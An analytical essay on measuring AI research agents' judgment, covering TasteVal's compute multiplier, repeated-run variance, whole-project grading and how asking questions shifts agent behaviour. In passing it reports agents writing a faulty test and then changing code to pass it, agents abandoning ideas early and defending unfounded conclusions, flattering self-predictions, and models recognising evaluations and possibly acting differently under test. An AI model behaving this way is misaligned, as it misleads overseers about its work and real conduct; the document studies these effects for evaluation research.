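Jaffe and Sherburn call the model under test the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment on one H100 and reports the results. The Researcher reads the report and decides what to try next. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run. The Researcher can't see the code or run any of its own, but it can follow the results as they come in and cancel an experiment that is going badly.

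The eight tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a ninth that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A small language model trains on the selection and is scored by its average loss on clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The first experiment in the published example sets a baseline by giving each language an equal share and filtering nothing, which means repeating the Zulu text more than four times.

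Two other models keep the roles separate. One rejects experiment descriptions that contain code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to do next. The Coder scores each submission on a validation set and a test set. The Researcher sees the validation score, but the final result comes from the test set, so a method that only fits quirks of the validation data doesn't improve the final result.

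A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Time spent thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, running each six times per task. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same Coder under the same limits, at least two to a task, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. A model's score is the average of its six runs, so its typical performance is compared with the best of about three people's attempts, a harder standard than a typical expert's.

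### From hours saved to a multiplier

The main score, the compute multiplier, measures how much GPU time the Researcher's choices save. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores, $s$. If $C(s)$ is the number of GPU hours a run took to reach $s$, the multiplier is

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

The weaker run counts as having used its whole budget. If the model needs 20 hours to reach the score the expert finished with after 40, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert passes a weak model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

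This comparison doesn't work for models far below or above the experts. All models that never reach the expert's first score look equally bad, and a model gets no credit for how far it exceeds the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into units of the expert baseline.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. By this estimate, it needed less than half as much GPU time as the best experts. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. Running the same tasks more often would do little to narrow it. Each Claude Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human run including salary.

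The best runs mostly combined known methods, sometimes with a modification. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the AI submissions with the published literature, and it found no new component in any of them. The experts' submissions were similar, with 72% combining known methods and 8% modifying one. TasteVal therefore measures how well a Researcher chooses and adapts known techniques given a clear goal, which is a large part of machine-learning research but not all of it.

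### Two growth rates from the same runs

Jaffe and Sherburn also calculate a performance multiplier, which ignores how quickly a run improved and looks only at where it finished. It gives 0 to a deliberately weak solution and 1 to the best expert's final score. The results look quite different:

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
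| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, maximum reasoning | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, medium reasoning | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 |

From Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose by a factor of 2.7, while the performance multiplier rose by only 13%. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Their performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no statistically reliable change in pace.

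Both trends can be right, because late improvements take much more work than early ones. Suppose the expert reaches 0.9 after 10 hours and needs the remaining 30 to reach 1. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a compute multiplier of 0.25. A later model that matches the expert has a final score only 11% higher, but its multiplier is 1, which is four times as high.

The performance multiplier uses an ordinary average over a model's runs on a task, which a few excellent runs can pull up, while a geometric mean gives more weight to poor runs. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.8 finishes slightly ahead of the best experts on one measure and behind them on the other, although the intervals are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

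The compute multiplier is more useful for deciding whether an agent can get more out of a fixed number of GPUs, while the performance multiplier matters more to someone who needs the best final model and has plenty of time. The choice also affects forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent growth of the compute multiplier into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI might speed up its own development. The probability that improving research taste alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues and that skills TasteVal doesn't test, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast, and it depends on measuring the runs by hours saved.

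Other choices make less difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run off at 10 GPU hours, the models ranked almost the same as they did at 40 hours, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97.

### Whether splitting the work distorts the score

A Researcher that can't see the code might miss something important, such as a bug or an odd pattern in the data. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do all the work itself on all eight tasks. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. The ratio of the Coder result to the solo result was 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so splitting the work may help or hurt somewhat, but there is no sign of a large effect.

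The two setups reached similar scores in different ways. When the model worked alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to pursue chance improvements on the validation data.

The check shows that Claude Opus 4.8 loses little by describing its experiments to a copy of itself. It doesn't rule out an effect of coding skill on the score, because the same model wrote the code in both setups. A stronger Researcher might lose more by relying on a weaker Coder, and a Researcher from another company might describe experiments in ways this Coder follows less accurately. Repeating some of the runs with a different Coder would show whether the models still rank in the same order.

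The human experts had to learn how to work with the Coder. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their descriptions per run, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, usually because the descriptions weren't detailed enough. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last 10 GPU hours, which suggests that directing an executor is a separate skill. Rejections use no GPU time, so they probably didn't lower the experts' scores much.

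TasteVal also requires the Researcher to keep working until the budget runs out, so the test measures when the Researcher gives up on an idea but not whether it would end a project at the right time.

### Hiding the metric

In the main test, the Researcher always has a definition of success and can check its progress in minutes. Success is often less clearly defined in real projects. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made new versions of four tasks. They told the Researcher that its submission would be scored but not how, and they removed its access to the validation data.

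Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both scores dropped by more than half, but with four tasks neither drop was statistically reliable. The experts could see the metric while they worked, so the lower scores don't show that models would do worse than experts if neither could see it.

Both models responded by building their own tests, but not equally well. Claude Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden test scores poorly. Deciding how to measure progress is part of research judgment, and an evaluation can only observe it by not supplying the measure. An evaluator could ask a model which test it would build, but would still need to run that test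 to see whether it tracked the hidden score.

### Longer thinking and predicted results

More reasoning appears to help on TasteVal, though it hardly changed the overall scores on TASTE-BENCH. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier on TasteVal rose from 0.58 with low reasoning effort to 0.97 with medium and 1.29 with maximum.

Jaffe and Sherburn then stopped the model from idling while an experiment ran, requiring it to keep working until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On the six tasks in this comparison, the model was 1.38 times as efficient with GPU time as at maximum effort, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement. Total cost rose by 53%. In the transcripts, the model searched the literature more widely, often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, and listed the conditions under which it would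 cancel an experiment.

The difference from TASTE-BENCH may be due to the models or the tasks. Longer thinking may also matter more in a live run, because a Researcher can look things up, prepare for several possible results and use what it learns in about 20 further experiments, while a model answering a TASTE-BENCH question can only reconsider a fixed record.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used the experiments to produce an answer score. They asked models 1,173 questions from four tasks. Each question gave the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same run, and asked for a prediction of the new validation score. To make errors comparable, Jaffe and Sherburn divided each one by the average change between earlier scores in that run. If earlier scores had changed by 0.10 on average, a prediction that was off by 0.04 had an error of 0.4.

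Repeating the run's last score gave an average error of 0.608, and the unavoidable error from chance was at least 0.211. Models have closed about half the gap between these figures and, on the current trend, would not close 90% of it until October 2030. Progress on this answer score therefore looks much slower than on the compute multiplier, though both come from the same set of tasks.

A Researcher can choose experiments well without predicting their scores accurately. If two experiments would score 0.8 and 0.6, a model that predicts 0.5 and 0.3 makes large errors but still picks the better one. An experiment whose result is hard to predict may also be a good choice, because it will teach the Researcher more. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't report predictions from the human experts, so it isn't clear whether people who choose experiments well are any better at predicting scores.

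### Why the same agent gets different results

An agent can make the same choice twice and get two different scores, partly because training starts from random numbers and processes data in a random order. Jaffe and Sherburn reran each of 24 experiments nine times with new random seeds and used these repeats to estimate the unavoidable error, 0.211. Even a forecaster who knew the true average result of every experiment would miss by about a fifth of the usual change from one experiment to the next.

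A Researcher can therefore easily mistake luck for progress. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much identical runs varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. Its estimated compute multiplier was still higher than theirs, so the score does not show this weakness in its judgment. An evaluator can find it by reading the transcripts.

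The code also adds noise, because two programs can both follow an experiment's description correctly and still differ in details that affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't have the Coder write the same experiment several times, so the noise is probably higher than they estimated.

The largest differences can come from early choices that the agent never revisits. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started the same agent eight times on a task adapted from a programming contest. The runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained after the agents had used much more compute. An evaluator who saw only the worst and best runs could easily conclude that different models produced them.

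To find out what the runs were doing, Cai and colleagues had a language model compare submissions in groups of three and pick the two with the most similar approaches. They used its answers to draw a map on which similar submissions lie close together. Most runs chose an approach early and made small improvements to it, staying in one area of the map, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin. Across five tasks, the maps correctly predicted 85% of comparisons that hadn't been used to draw them, compared with 50% for guessing.

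This spread could count as noise or as poor judgment. The early choice may be partly luck, but a good researcher would consider another approach once results stopped improving. An agent that keeps refining a weak approach is failing at part of the task.

The method *Fork-and-Flush* is named after provides some evidence. Cai and colleagues start four copies of the agent at set points in a run, giving each copy all the files produced so far but none of the conversation. After a short trial, the copy with the highest score continues and the others stop. The table shows average scores on 11 tasks, with each task's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Every method had the same total budget.

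| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One uninterrupted run | 0.45 |
| Clearing the conversation | 0.55 |
| Trying several copies that keep the conversation | 0.57 |
| Trying several copies without the conversation | 0.71 |

Clearing the conversation improved results even though the model and its files stayed the same, which suggests that the agent's earlier reasoning was part of what kept it on the same approach. Combining this with several attempts produced a larger gain. On a task about packing shapes into a small area, three of the four fresh copies stayed with the existing approach, while the fourth switched to a very different one in its first submission. That run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for uninterrupted runs. An evaluator who had seen only one continuation from that point would probably have concluded that the agent doesn't change its approach.

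Cai and colleagues also looked for the conditions that make runs differ most. They repeatedly ran three small open models on a logic puzzle whose difficulty they could adjust by adding variables. The runs agreed when the puzzle was so easy that all of them succeeded or so hard that all of them failed. They differed most when a model's performance was about halfway between random guessing and that of a specialised solver. If research tasks behave the same way, a single run is least reliable on the tasks that a model can only just manage. TasteVal's six runs per task reduce this problem but don't remove it.

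### The better plan depends on who builds it

Noise from execution averages out over enough runs. The executor's ability doesn't, and it can change which direction is better.

Suppose an agent is choosing between two plans. Plan A works 80% of the time when somebody builds it properly, but this agent builds it properly only 30% of the time. Plan B works only 40% of the time, but the agent builds it properly 90% of the time. If a badly built plan never works, the chances of success are

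$$P(A) = 0.30 \times 0.80 = 24\%, \qquad P(B) = 0.90 \times 0.40 = 36\%$$

The agent should choose plan B if it has to do the work itself. If it can hand the work to an engineer who builds everything properly, plan A is twice as likely to succeed as plan B. The two plans are equally likely to succeed if the executor builds plan A properly 45% of the time and is as reliable as this agent on plan B.

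So the value of a direction $c$ depends on the executor $e$ as well as the history $h$, and the better direction has the higher $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, c, e]$. Asking an agent only which direction is better leaves out $e$. The agent might reasonably answer "plan A" because it pictures a competent engineer doing the work, then work on plan B because it knows its own limits. An evaluator who compared the answer with the action would conclude that the agent failed to act on its judgment, even though both were sensible. Stating in the question who will carry out the plan removes the ambiguity.

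Hindsight labels depend on how well the agent carried out each option. In the embedding case from TASTE-BENCH, retraining won because an agent wrote a working training script and finished within the time limit, after earlier attempts had timed out. For a less capable agent, rescaling the table might have been the better choice. The label can also go out of date as models get better at coding, because ambitious plans that used to fail may start to succeed.

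TasteVal uses the same Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, for every model, which makes the scores comparable but ties them to that Coder. A model that proposes elaborate experiments could do well when Claude Opus 4.8 builds them and badly when it has to build them itself. A model that keeps its experiments simple because it makes mistakes in complicated code might look unambitious in TasteVal, although the same caution would help it when it works alone. The fixed Coder is a good approximation for a laboratory that plans to pair a model with strong engineers or a strong coding agent. To predict how an agent will do alone, an evaluator should let it write its own code, as Jaffe and Sherburn did in their check on the split.

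### Whole projects graded by the original researchers

TasteVal supplies the problem and usually the measure of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a much more expensive test in which the agent gets only a research question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took two questions from papers that were not yet public, so no agent could look up the answers. One was whether changes to a language model's weights could control separate parts of its personality. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

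Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each project and $3,000 for its own running costs, plus GPU time for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference, and researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality got a 2 and the one on tables got a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty GPU machines. Their initial ideas were also good and resembled the original researchers' first approaches. If the agents had been stopped at that point and asked for a plan, they would probably have scored well, especially on a test that scores similarity to the researchers' choices, as Gong and colleagues' does.

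The problems began when the agents tested those ideas. They used small or artificial datasets and gave up on their most ambitious ideas after weak experiments. In the personality project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but stopped exploring after five hours, having tried only the first. In the other project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work, and spent most of the remaining time supporting that conclusion. One of the original authors called this inference "a huge leap".

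Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. TasteVal couldn't have revealed this fault, because its Researchers have to use their whole GPU budget. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished about level with the best experts in TasteVal. The two results are compatible if the model is good at improving a known measure and much worse at deciding what evidence would answer a question. TasteVal's lower scores when the metric was hidden fit this explanation, although Jaffe and Sherburn ran that version with other models.

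The early commitment also resembles what Cai and colleagues found. The agents could have started fresh copies of themselves without the history of failed attempts, but they rarely did so to look for a new approach. A software fault cleared the conversation 14 times in one project and five times in the other, but neither agent changed direction as a result. Each time, the agents went back to the same project files, and nobody was running several copies to see whether one would try something else.

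A grade for a whole paper covers much more than judgment. The original authors also marked the papers down for unclear writing, and both papers were over the page limit. The evidence about judgment comes mainly from the logs, which record when the agents dropped each idea and why. Even with the logs, Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

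The graders may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers, because they had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers who designed the test also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, the agents raised many of the same objections when they reviewed their own work.

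When the project on tables was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, the agent showed similar weaknesses but spent its budget differently. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its best one properly. But it found and used a dataset with a real shift in the data, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 tested its ideas on artificial shifts until its final experiments.

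Two questions and so few runs aren't enough to show how often agents abandon good ideas too early. Each additional project needs an unpublished paper, thousands of dollars and days of an expert's time. Rerunning only the hours in which an agent dropped its first hypothesis would cost much less and would show whether the agent usually drops it.

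## How being asked changes the answer and what follows

Asking a research agent for its judgment can affect it in three ways. The agent learns from the question that it has a decision to make, which it may not have noticed. The wording and the listed options then influence the reply. If the exchange stays in the agent's history, it may also influence the rest of the run. Asking a temporary copy of the agent instead prevents only this last effect.

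### Pointing out the decision

Suppose an agent notices a decision without help with probability $n$. When it considers the options, it takes the better one with probability $p$. When it doesn't notice, it happens to be on the better course anyway with probability $d$. Its action score is then

$$A = np + (1-n)d$$

On a scratch copy, the question always alerts the agent, so its answer score is $p$. With $n = 0.4$, $p = 0.8$ and $d = 0.3$, the agent scores 80% on answers and 50% on actions. The agent would appear to ignore its own judgment often, even though it acted on that judgment whenever it used it.

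In the search study by Zhang and colleagues, the agents' unprompted comments mostly matched the scratch copy's verdicts, so noticing wasn't the problem. Noticing may matter more in research, where a stalled approach is harder to spot than a paragraph on the wrong subject.

The closest evidence comes from programming. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix bugs using the same agent software. The software's standard instructions give the model a plan, which is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. Without the plan, two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from reading the code to editing it. All four models fixed fewer bugs, and DeepSeek-R1's results fell the most. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate.

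An instruction is stronger than a question, so this doesn't show how much effect a question alone would have. The extra step also sometimes hurt the agents. On some bugs that they fixed only without the plan, the plan had led them to write a faulty test and then repeatedly change the code to satisfy it.

Leaving one step out of the plan generally did more harm than having no plan, although part of that result comes from DeepSeek-R1, which began writing malformed commands. If questions have the same effect, a list of options that omits a quick check could make an agent less likely to think of one.

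A good researcher also has to know when not to reconsider a decision. An agent that reconsiders its approach at every step would waste most of its budget, but it could do very well on questions asked only at real decision points. Observing the whole run would show that it reconsiders too often.

An evaluator can estimate how much the alert contributes by varying how much the question reveals. In the embedding case, "What will you do next?" reveals less than "Should you change your approach?", and a question that mentions retraining reveals the most. If the agent recommends retraining only when the question mentions it, the agent can recognise a good direction but probably wouldn't have looked for one.

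### How the format shapes the answer

Mahajan and colleagues found that the answers a model is allowed to give can determine whether its stated and revealed preferences seem to agree. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They measured stated preferences by having each model compare the values two at a time, and what they call revealed preferences by having it choose between two actions in each of 3,000 written dilemmas. Choosing an action counts as a win for the values it supports and a loss for the values behind the other action.

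This gives two rankings of the same values. Mahajan and colleagues compared them with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. In some versions, the model could also answer that the two options were equal or that the choice depended on the situation.

| Comparing values | Choosing in dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
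|---|---|---|
| Must pick one | Must pick one | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must pick one | Much higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

The analysis drops neutral answers from both rankings. When comparing values, models gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time, so the ranking in the second version uses only the comparisons where a model had a definite preference. In the third version, some models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma, leaving too few choices for a reliable ranking. A correlation near zero there is therefore weak evidence that a model's choices conflict with its stated values.

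The format also affects whether agreement rises with model capability. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, agreement and capability had a correlation of 0.58 in the second version and no reliable relationship in the other two versions.

The same thing could easily happen with research decisions. Suppose an agent has a clear preference at 60 of 100 decision points and follows it 90% of the time. At the other 40 it has no preference, so its answer and its action agree half the time. If it must always choose, they agree at 54 + 20 = 74 of the 100 points. If the same agent can say that it has no preference, they agree at 54 of the 60 points where it states one, or 90%. An evaluator who reports the 90% should also report that the agent left 40 decisions open, because otherwise an agent could improve its score by answering only when the choice is easy.

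Requiring models to act on their choices doesn't remove these effects. Wang and colleagues made models begin the task they chose, and still found that several models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the question. They corrected for this in their analysis.

Asking for reasons can also change the choice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared three ways of asking models about affordable housing. When the models had to give reasons before choosing, their choices differed from their direct answers in 20.6% of cases for Qwen, 29.7% for Phi and 35.3% for Gemma. When they chose first and explained afterwards, the figures were 3.6%, 20.6% and 1.4%. Giving reasons first made a clear difference for Qwen and Gemma, while Phi's choices were unstable either way. Phi's changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so comparing average scores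 would have missed them.

An evaluator can also ask an agent what it would do, rather than which direction is better, but models seem to be poor at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions with their behaviour in nine evaluations, which tested for things such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool. The correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items. Models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well as their answers about themselves. First-person wording mainly made the answers more flattering. An agent that says it would abandon a failing approach may therefore be describing what it thinks a good agent does.

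A question can also disturb the state it is supposed to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used probes to estimate states such as interest or focus from a model's internal activity. Asking the model to rate one of these states moved the probe's reading of it by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the reading after an ordinary next message. Asking about the length of the model's last reply moved the reading just as far. They never added the rating question to the continuing conversation, so this happened under the same conditions as asking on a scratch copy.

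Their eight models were small, and a change in internal activity doesn't necessarily change how well a model performs. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models for their confidence made no difference to their accuracy on eight tasks. A request for confidence may well be less disruptive than a question that names a new direction, because the request gives the model nothing else to consider.

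### Defaults and suggestions

Small changes in how a question presents the options can have large effects. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) gave models a game originally designed for people. The player sees a table of baskets with hidden numbers of prizes, spends points to reveal individual cells, and picks a basket. In some rounds, the game offers one basket as a default before the player reveals anything. In *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, Dolan (2026) reports that people took the default 88% of the time, while several of the 14 models in the study took it 99% or 100% of the time.

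But taking the default was usually sensible. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that the default was the basket with the most prizes. In that version, four models that nearly always accepted the default averaged 179.5 points, compared with 174.9 for people and a best possible average of 183.6. A high acceptance rate alone therefore does not show that a model chose badly.

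Suggestions are a better test because the game chose at random which basket to suggest at the start of a round. People accepted these suggestions 35% of the time in the published study. In the earlier version, the eight models accepted them between 62% and 99% of the time. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o and people both earned about 171 points. With an early suggestion, people earned 172 and no model earned more than 159. Models also followed unhelpful highlighting more than people did. When the game made it cheaper to reveal information about a less valuable prize, people started with that prize 57% of the time, and most models did so 83–100% of the time.

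Some newer reasoning models came closer to human levels of sensitivity, but not consistently, and they used a lot of computing. More reasoning can also make a model more sensitive to a different kind of cue. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) ran 3,600 shopping agents in a simulated grocery store. A high reasoning setting weakened the effect of defaults, mainly in the larger models, but strengthened the effect of social influence, mainly in the smaller ones.

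These experiments cover values, opinions, games and shopping, and none measures research judgment. A research agent may depend less on the wording of a question because its long history contains relevant evidence. Still, the experiments give evaluators good reason to check whether wording affects its answers. "Should you continue with the current approach or switch?" presents one option as the default, and "Have you considered retraining?" sounds like a suggestion. An evaluator can reword the question to favour each direction in turn, as Pan and colleagues do with the order of the options in TASTE-BENCH.

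### When the answer stays in the history

If an agent can still read a choice it stated earlier, that statement may affect what it does next. The effect is clearest when the agent had no preference to begin with. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to choose secretly from ten numbered options. Without a written choice, the model's later answers were spread across all ten. When the researchers let it pick one and put that choice in its history, its later preference matched it about 99% of the time.

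Keeping to a recorded number is reasonable in that game, because nothing favours one number over another. But many research decisions are also close. If an agent is equally likely to retrain or rescale, asking it once during the live run could lead it to follow an arbitrary answer for hours.

An earlier answer can also affect the reply to a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put a "yes" or "no" in a model's own previous turn and then asked a different question about the same subject. One pair of questions asked whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. The first answer shifted the odds of the second in all 22 models, although nobody had asked them to be consistent. The direction of the shift depended on the questions and the model. In one model, changing only the general instructions reversed the first answer's effect on the second.

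*AMEL* (2026) found a similar but small effect when models judged one item after another. A history of mostly negative or mostly positive answers shifted the next answer in the same direction, by an average of 0.17 standard deviations. The shift was statistically reliable in 10 of 12 models and larger where the model was less certain. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, so an evaluator can't assume that a few questions in a long run are harmless.

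Some of this may fade as models improve. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models committed to a position far more often when the prompt attributed it to their own past judgment than when the same content came from elsewhere. The effect was much weaker in newer models.

A model can also fail to follow a preference it has stated, even when that preference is in its prompt. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own ranking of the 16 values and told it to apply that ranking to the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and it consistently moved the Claude models' choices further away. An agent can use a recorded number without interpreting it, but it has to work out what a ranking of values implies in each case. A research agent might therefore follow a specific statement like "retrain the table" more closely than a general one like "abandon approaches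 that aren't working".

These studies measure one answer after another. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, come closer to testing conduct. They ran three models on household, web and software tasks, once without a plan and once after the model had written a plan that stayed in its history. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, success rose in six and fell in six, with changes ranging from −2.4 to +4.4 percentage points.

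The agents often departed from their plans. They completed the planned steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark, and did so less often when the plans were longer. On the household tasks, agents followed about 37–50% of plans with four or five steps and 5–21% of plans with six or seven. These figures are approximate because the program that checked whether agents followed their plans agreed only modestly with human annotators, who also agreed only modestly with each other.

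Asking for a plan did not reliably improve success, but it may still have changed what the agents did, since an agent can take a different approach and succeed just as often. The comparison also combines the effect of thinking about a plan with the effect of rereading it. Deleting the plan before the agent starts work would separate the two.

There is even less evidence about asking for forecasts. *Last Step Matters* (2026) asked a search agent for its confidence in three ways, including in a separate call after each step. Under all three, confidence early in the run was a poor guide to failure. This suggests the finding doesn't depend on how the agent is asked, but the comparison wasn't designed to show whether being asked changed how the agent searched afterwards. In TasteVal's extra-thinking runs, the model often wrote down predictions before seeing results, but it also did much else that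 could have helped.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a question on a research agent's later choice of direction. A suitable test would run many continuations from the same history, keep the question and the agent's reply in only half of them, and compare the directions the agents choose. Another group should get an irrelevant question of similar length, because Martorell and Bianchi found that an unrelated question shifted the internal state just as much.

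### What is known from people

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for decades. Asking people whether they intend to do something, such as vote or give blood, makes them slightly more likely to do it, which is known as the question-behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and estimated the effect at 0.24 standard deviations. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, estimated it at 0.14 and found smaller effects in the more carefully controlled studies.

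Thinking aloud seems to have less influence. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies that compared people who worked silently with people who spoke as they worked. Saying their thoughts aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but having to describe or explain them improved it.

A substantial change in people's intentions produces a smaller change in their behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

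The methods carry over to research agents better than the numbers do. An evaluator needs a comparison group of agents that nobody questioned, and should treat asking for reasons as a stronger intervention than asking for a choice. The evaluator also shouldn't assume that a question will change an agent's actions as much as it changes its stated plan.

The effect sizes depend on human memory and motives. A person may half-forget a question by the following week, while the exact words remain available to a model at every step until they drop out of its history. An evaluator can also remove the question's effect by discarding the copy of the model that answered it, which is impossible with a person. The result on thinking aloud doesn't transfer directly either, because a reasoning model's written thoughts are part of how it reaches its answer, so there is no silent version of the same process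 to compare.

### Actions can be reactive too

Supporters of answer scores can reply that watching an agent work also changes what it does, because the agent may realise that the task is a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models did better with transcripts of agents at work than with transcripts of ordinary chats.

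An agent that recognises a test may choose differently. If it expects a grader, it might run extra checks it would skip in ordinary work, or concentrate on whatever the grader is likely to measure. It might also doubt that its choice has any consequences. Wang and colleagues stopped their models 300 tokens into the longer tasks, but the models didn't know this when they chose. A model that guessed it would never have to finish would have had less reason to avoid a tedious task.

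The working environment also contains nudges. A project's notes may recommend a method, or a training script may have a default setting. If agents follow these cues as readily as they do in the basket game, an action score partly measures how somebody set up the project. Repeating the test with a different default would show how much the setup affects the score.

These problems weaken action scores, but they don't make answer scores better. An agent that recognises a staged project can recognise it just as easily on the scratch copy, where it can also react to the question. Records of ordinary research avoid both the staging and the question, but the evaluator has to find the decision points afterwards, and different agents will have faced different ones.

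## When a good plan has value though the agent would not carry it out

Some uses of a research agent depend on what it says and hardly at all on what it would do. A researcher can ask an agent which experiment to run next and then run it without the agent's help. A small model can write advice for a stronger agent that does the work. A program can read an agent's choice and carry it out. A supervisor can also approve an agent's plan before work starts, but this case is less clear-cut because the same agent usually does the work.

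Suppose an adviser picks the better direction with probability $a$, and the executor would pick it unaided with probability $b$. If the executor follows a fraction $f$ of the advice, whether or not it is right, the chance that it takes the better direction is

$$P = fa + (1-f)b = b + f(a-b)$$

The adviser's own conduct doesn't appear in the formula. With $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.5$ and $f = 0.7$, the executor takes the better direction 71% of the time instead of 50%. But an adviser that is right 60% of the time will do harm if the executor would have been right 70% of the time on its own. The answer score therefore has to be compared with how often the executor chooses correctly without advice. An executor that can tell good advice from bad will do better than the formula predicts.

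### Models that only give advice

*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes a small model that reads each task and writes advice for a larger one. Training rewards the small model based on how well the larger one then does the task. The small model never attempts the task itself, so it has no actions on the task to score.

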